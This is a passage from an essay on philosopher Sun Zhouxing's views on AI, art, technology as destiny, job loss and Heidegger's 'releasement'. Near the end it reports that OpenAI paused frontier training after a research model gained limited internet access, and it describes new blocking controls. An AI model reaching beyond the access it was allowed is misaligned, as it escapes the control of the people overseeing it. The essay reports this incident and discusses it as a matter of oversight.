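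Sun says AI can also make art, if art means change that nobody expected. He calls AI a "living body" because it changes in this way. He also suggests that AI has self-consciousness, if that means feedback about one's own actions. Both conclusions depend on broad definitions, since the weather also changes in ways nobody expected and a thermostat also has feedback about its own actions.

Sun Yao likes AI and has long used graphics software, but he says the experience that belongs to him alone is struggling with the canvas and feeling drawn into it. When software gives him a striking effect, he compares it with what he has seen and felt himself. He doesn't present this as a theory, but his account is closer to the Fudan lecture than what Sun Zhouxing says in the same conversation. If the remainder is continuous, bodily and tied to living tissue, it should be in the painter's arm. The idea for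 a work is the part most easily put into a sentence, and sentences are Shannon information, so Sun Zhouxing brings art closer to what language models do best when he shifts it from the hand to the idea.

Sun still appeals to experience to some extent. Su reports him as saying that AI cannot replace human emotion, life experience or embodied memory. Sun's planned exhibition of unlabelled paintings would test only whether viewers can tell human paintings from AI ones.

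### The day of the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on the day of the interview, was a harder test than any painting. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

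Mathematics isn't on Sun's list of examples, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't contradict the list. It is stronger evidence against Nicolelis. *The True Creator of Everything* treats mathematics, like art, as a product of the human brain, and he said a computer would never produce mathematical intuition. Either Claude had something that served the same purpose as intuition, or the hardest mathematics doesn't require it.

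The proof doesn't refute Gödel. He showed that some true statements are unprovable in a given system, and the Riemann hypothesis has turned out not to be one of them. The proof also doesn't show that Claude experienced anything. We can infer little from it about art, because nobody can check a painting line by line as a computer can check a proof.

Sun could point out that the presentiment came from a person, Bernhard Riemann, who thought his hypothesis very probable, tried briefly to prove it and put it aside. But machines now help choose the questions too. In *人类最后只剩签字权？* ("Will Humans Be Left Only with the Right to Sign?"), an interview from October 2026, Shen Yang of Tsinghua University says his team had AI collect 118,511 mathematical conjectures and rank the best hundred. Goldbach's conjecture, the best known in China, came 49th. Shen expects machines to produce mathematics faster than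 people can understand it, so that human checking and understanding become scarce. At fifty lines a page, the Lean proof would fill 340,000 pages. Understanding the proof may be a better candidate for what is left to people than finding it was, although people would value that understanding mainly for their own sake.

### Is the remainder only a comfort?

A few weeks before the reports of the Fudan lecture, the scholar and essayist Xu Ben (2026) asked in *AI无法取代人，是一种"修辞性的安慰"吗？* whether "AI cannot replace humans" is a "rhetorical comfort". Xu doesn't discuss Sun. He was criticizing Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said at Carnegie Mellon University in May that AI amplifies human abilities without changing human purpose.

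Xu objects that people who talk about "human purpose" when discussing AI present an ideal as a fact about everybody, crediting the whole species with noble purposes. Aristotle and Kant described what people aim at when their highest powers are fully developed, and knew that many people never develop them that far. Xu adds that a purpose isn't necessarily worthwhile, since the fraudster Bernard Madoff kept a very clear sense of purpose for decades. He writes that one could just as well say that AI can't replace human loneliness, emptiness and boredom, and ask what that amounts to.

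Sun has a fair answer to the charge that his view is comforting. He tells painters that machines will surpass their manual skill and audiences that the natural human is ending, which few people would find soothing. His claim is also more definite than Huang's. Gödelian information either exists and resists digitisation or it doesn't, and at the exhibition opening he asked whether anything of the kind exists without assuming that it does. He also doesn't claim that everyone questions deeply, since he worries that people are giving this up through outsourcing.

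Xu's point about worth is harder for Sun to answer. A toothache is continuous, biochemical and full of lived experience, but nobody regards it as a defence of humanity. Sun needs to explain why these qualities matter, beyond the fact that AI can't reproduce them. He also told Su that to defend their disciplines, humanities scholars must work out what can't be digitised, which gives them a motive to find something whether or not it exists.

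*哲学AI* ("Philosophical AI"), by Sun Xiangchen, Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi (2026), describes attempts to set up an "ontological isolation" between humans and AI as the negative kind of AI philosophy. The three want philosophers to work with AI. Sun Xiangchen, who teaches in the Fudan school where the lecture took place, demonstrated this by debating an AI agent modelled on a well-known living philosopher.

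## Whether technology can be resisted, and how people should live with it

Sun thinks it is too late to resist technology. In the Yitiao interview of about 2024, he said that no remaining force could resist it and that it has become humanity's "established destiny" (既定命运). He had just warned that AI and other new technologies could destroy natural humans, and he called cheering for technology naive, but he also said that constant worry is useless.

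His main reason is that nobody seems to be in charge. He said technology now looks like a system that runs itself, and his answer to whether Elon Musk, Jensen Huang or Bill Gates is driving it was yes and no. He also expected artists who sue over AI copying their style to lose, because they probably couldn't even find a "subject" to hold responsible.

But people can sometimes stop a process that nobody directs. Nobody is in charge of a traffic jam, for example, but a city can reduce traffic by charging cars to enter the centre. The artists could also identify companies to sue, and in January 2023 three of them took Stability AI and Midjourney to court in California.

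Heidegger offers Sun a better argument. In "The Question Concerning Technology", he describes the technological ordering of the world as a "destining" (*Geschick*), which comes to an age without anyone in it choosing it. He adds that this is not a fate that compels, and that people become free by listening to it without simply obeying. He rejects both pushing blindly ahead with technology and rebelling helplessly against it, much as Sun rejects both cheering and worry. But Sun's word 既定 means "already settled", which is stronger than anything Heidegger says here.

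### Work, income and boredom

Sun's most concrete prediction is mass unemployment. He told Yitiao that China had two or three million bank tellers, once an enviable job, and asked what use they would be now that money is electronic. He expects the first jobs to go to be repetitive ones, such as those on assembly lines and supermarket tills, and those that consist mainly of calculating and weighing things up, such as accounting, appraisal and programming. He had heard that AI would replace 80 per cent of jobs, and said he knew that day would come but not when.

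Technology executives often answer that every industrial revolution has created new jobs. Sun told Su in November 2026, "I don't believe it." He said this replacement goes further than steam or electricity did, because much of the work will no longer need human labor.

Bank tellers are an awkward example for Sun. The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers in the United States did not fall as cash machines spread. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more. Teller numbers fell later, when customers began banking on their phones. Sun's forecast therefore depends on whether AI can also do the new jobs it creates. Cash machines couldn't advise customers on mortgages, but a general-purpose AI may learn new jobs as quickly as employers create them.

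Sun gives few details about how society should redistribute its wealth and support people without work. He told Su that welfare states have already prepared for this, and he believes China is preparing too. He doesn't say whether he means a basic income, public ownership of the machines or something else, although his hopeful reading of Marx depends on the answer.

Sun says more about how to organise a life in which leisure is normal. In his "age of long-lived boredom", he wants people to use philosophy and art to plan long lives, create new kinds of happiness and meet their spiritual needs. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week within a century and had a similar worry about what people would do with the rest of their time. Rich countries became about as rich as he expected, but their people kept working, partly because they wanted more things. Wealth alone hasn't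 produced Sun's age of boredom, which would also require employers to stop needing workers.

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed about half as many library books. They were also poor and frightened, so the study can't show what people without work would do if they had a secure income. But it does suggest that Sun is right to treat the use of free time as a problem separate from income.

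### "Let be"

When Yitiao asked how ordinary people should face AI, Sun described his own confusion. He teaches children not to play with their phones, but he can't control the time he spends on his own. He didn't know whether to replace a phone he had used for two or three years, or whether to support gene editing. He said he could only remind himself to be open and to relax, or "let be", as he put it in English. Being open includes tolerating contradictions, he said, because the world is already broken and full of conflict. He also said that people shouldn't strain too hard or want too much, and that it is reasonable to express their desires in moderation, without hurrying.

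Sun doesn't mention Heidegger in this answer, but the advice closely resembles a speech that Heidegger gave in 1955 in Messkirch, his home town. Heidegger called it "Gelassenheit", a word from the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart that English translators usually render as "releasement". It means letting go of the will to control things. Heidegger recommended two attitudes:

- **Releasement toward things** means saying yes and no to technical devices at once. People use them, but stay free enough to put them down at any time.
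- **Openness to the mystery** means staying attentive to a meaning in the technological world that remains hidden.

He also said in the speech that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians could brake or steer the history of the atomic age. So releasement was his answer to the situation Sun describes, in which people can neither stop technology nor leave it.

Sun's version of releasement is less demanding than Heidegger's. Heidegger wanted a difficult kind of thinking, whereas "don't want too much" is closer to ordinary advice about stress. Sun would probably admit that, by Heidegger's standard, a man who can't put down his phone hasn't achieved releasement. The advice is also easier for a professor to follow than for a teller who has just lost her job, and she would need the redistribution first.

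### If technology is fate, why speak up?

In the same answer, Sun says that ordinary people are mostly onlookers, or in Chinese slang the "melon-eating crowd" (吃瓜群众), who receive and use technology and may gain or suffer from it. But he argues that, since anyone with a phone can now learn about the latest advances and react to them almost at once, everyone has a responsibility to speak about technology and to join as a citizen in discussing it and its consequences.

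A duty to speak is hard to reconcile with an "established destiny", because such a duty normally assumes that speaking can change something. People who are told that nothing can resist technology also have a good reason to keep quiet, and their silence would make the claim more likely to come true.

Sun's taste in art adds to the difficulty, because he evidently doesn't think artistic protest is pointless. He told Su that the clay-covered performers he admired in Hamburg were protesting against the way politics is done under the rule of technology. He also praised Joseph Beuys's view that art should remake society through individual action.

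His two claims are consistent if "fate" refers to living in a technological world rather than to every technology someone invents. People can't opt out of that world, but they can still decide whether to allow embryo editing, who should profit from AI, or how old a child should be before getting a phone. Heidegger's distinction between listening and obeying supports this reading, as does Sun's remark to Su that AI will surpass humans "unless we decide to stop it". On this reading, "no force can resist technology" is a forecast of what people will choose, though they could choose otherwise.

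On this reading, Sun is making a forecast, and evidence can count against it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. A court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for three years, and since 2021 Chinese criminal law has banned implanting edited embryos. Sun's new human type needs changes to the body as well as the mind. If bans like this one last, citizens and their governments will have held back a large part of what Sun calls fate.

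### Struggle, development and not giving way

No direct debate on this question between Sun and another scholar has turned up, and the talks by Zhao Lin, Chen Fan and Mei Hong were not replies to him.

Zhao, a philosopher at Wuhan University, spoke about the humanist spirit from ancient Greece to the age of AI at the same Fudan conference where Sun placed his hopes in art and philosophy. According to Shangguan's summary, Zhao thinks that people have to go along with the general trend of the AI age and its laws, but must not lose their freedom to algorithms. He said they should at least jump a little, or "struggle" (挣扎).

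Zhao and Sun agree about the trend, but Sun advises people to relax, while Zhao advises them to struggle. Zhao's position has the advantage of making clear that freedom is at stake. But the summary doesn't specify what people should struggle against. They could refuse a recommended video or an algorithm's decision about a loan, for example, and only the second is likely to require a change in the law.

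Chen directs a research centre for the philosophy of science and technology at Northeastern University in China. In October 2026 he gave a talk at East China Normal University about four questions that China's leadership had put to that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Shangguan lists them as how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to keep algorithmic decisions safe, how governance can keep up with ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit as gaps widen. Chen sorts them into questions of existence, safety, ethics and justice. He says all four ultimately point to the free, all-round development of people, an ideal from Marx.

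Chen's ideal gives technology a purpose, and so a standard by which people can reject some uses of it. An AI system that makes a factory more productive but leaves its workers with nothing to learn would fail. But the standard is people's development, and Sun expects technology to change people themselves. If a brain implant makes someone cleverer but less able to be alone, Chen's ideal doesn't settle whether she has developed. The ideal works best where people still broadly agree about what a good life includes.

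Mei, a computer scientist at Peking University, holds the views furthest from Sun's. In October 2026 an association of the university's Shanghai alumni published a survey of Mei's public remarks, *"我们不能主动让位"* ("We Cannot Voluntarily Give Way"). The association says that Mei has been asking since 2020 what AI should do, while most people ask what it can do. He accepts that machines may surpass people in perception, such as recognising images, but wants extreme caution about machines that could surpass them in cognition.

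Mei comes from software engineering, where a system's reliability matters more than its most impressive feature. He considers the opacity of large language models their greatest weakness. At a data conference in Guiyang in August 2026, he asked whether all use of data should now go through such models, and said there was no need to use an ox-cleaver to kill a chicken. His example was the online government services that save Chinese citizens from going from office to office, which work by linking records and don't need a large model.

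The example usefully corrects Sun by dividing "technology" into separate decisions. An official in Guiyang who chooses a simple database over a language model is deciding which technology people will live with, not resisting technology itself. Mei's forecasts are less convincing. He said that large models can't create something from nothing or do anything beyond human expectations. That is hard to maintain after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. His case for caution doesn't depend on those forecasts, and it becomes more urgent if they are wrong.

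### Can anyone slow it down?

Governments have slowed particular uses of AI. The philosopher Tong Shijun, writing for Yicai in July 2026, repeats several examples from an article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. China stopped issuing new licences for self-driving cars after robotaxis caused a traffic jam in Wuhan in April. That month, a Chinese court ruled that companies may not dismiss staff on the grounds that AI has replaced them. Schmidt also found Chinese technology executives much more cautious about speed than those in Silicon Valley.

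Tong offers a way to think about such brakes. In the 1890s Yan Fu translated Thomas Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics* into Chinese and left "ethics" out of the title. Huxley had distinguished the "cosmic process", in which creatures struggle to survive, from the "ethical process", in which sympathy and self-restraint lead people to protect the weak. Nobody began the cosmic process or can abolish it, but Huxley thought social progress consisted of the ethical process. Something can therefore be a fate in Sun's sense and still be worth opposing. The news site Guancha quotes the AI researcher Zeng Yi saying more bluntly, at a forum in Beijing that July, that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI.

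Slowing the most advanced AI itself is harder, and OpenAI tried to do so twice in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in one kind of training and said that the company's largest planned run remained on hold. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. ChatGPT kept running throughout, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more safeguards.

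Someone who thinks technology can be resisted could point out that the training stopped when people decided to stop it. Speaking up seems to have helped as well. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers voiced concerns. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's new caution partly to resignations and to public warnings from former staff. These insiders had much more influence than Sun's melon-eating crowd, but they were doing what he says citizens should do.

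Sun could reply that the pause lasted eleven days and was meant to make further training possible. OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had already reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping". The remedy was also more technology, since 北京商报 reports that OpenAI added blocking controls in two independent layers and planned further measures to keep the next model from straying from its task. Heidegger would have recognised this pattern of treating a danger from technology as one more technical problem.

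The pause refutes the claim that nothing can stop AI development even briefly. It is little evidence about whether anyone can stop it for long, because OpenAI never tried to. The main obstacle to a long pause is competition. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, and that agreement might be difficult. Countries face the same problem. Tong recalls that an interviewer asked the US vice-president, JD Vance, in 2025 whether the government could pause an AI that was out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether China would pause too. If rivals agreed on a pause and kept to it even after they began losing customers because of it, Sun would find that much harder to explain than one company's eleven-day pause.
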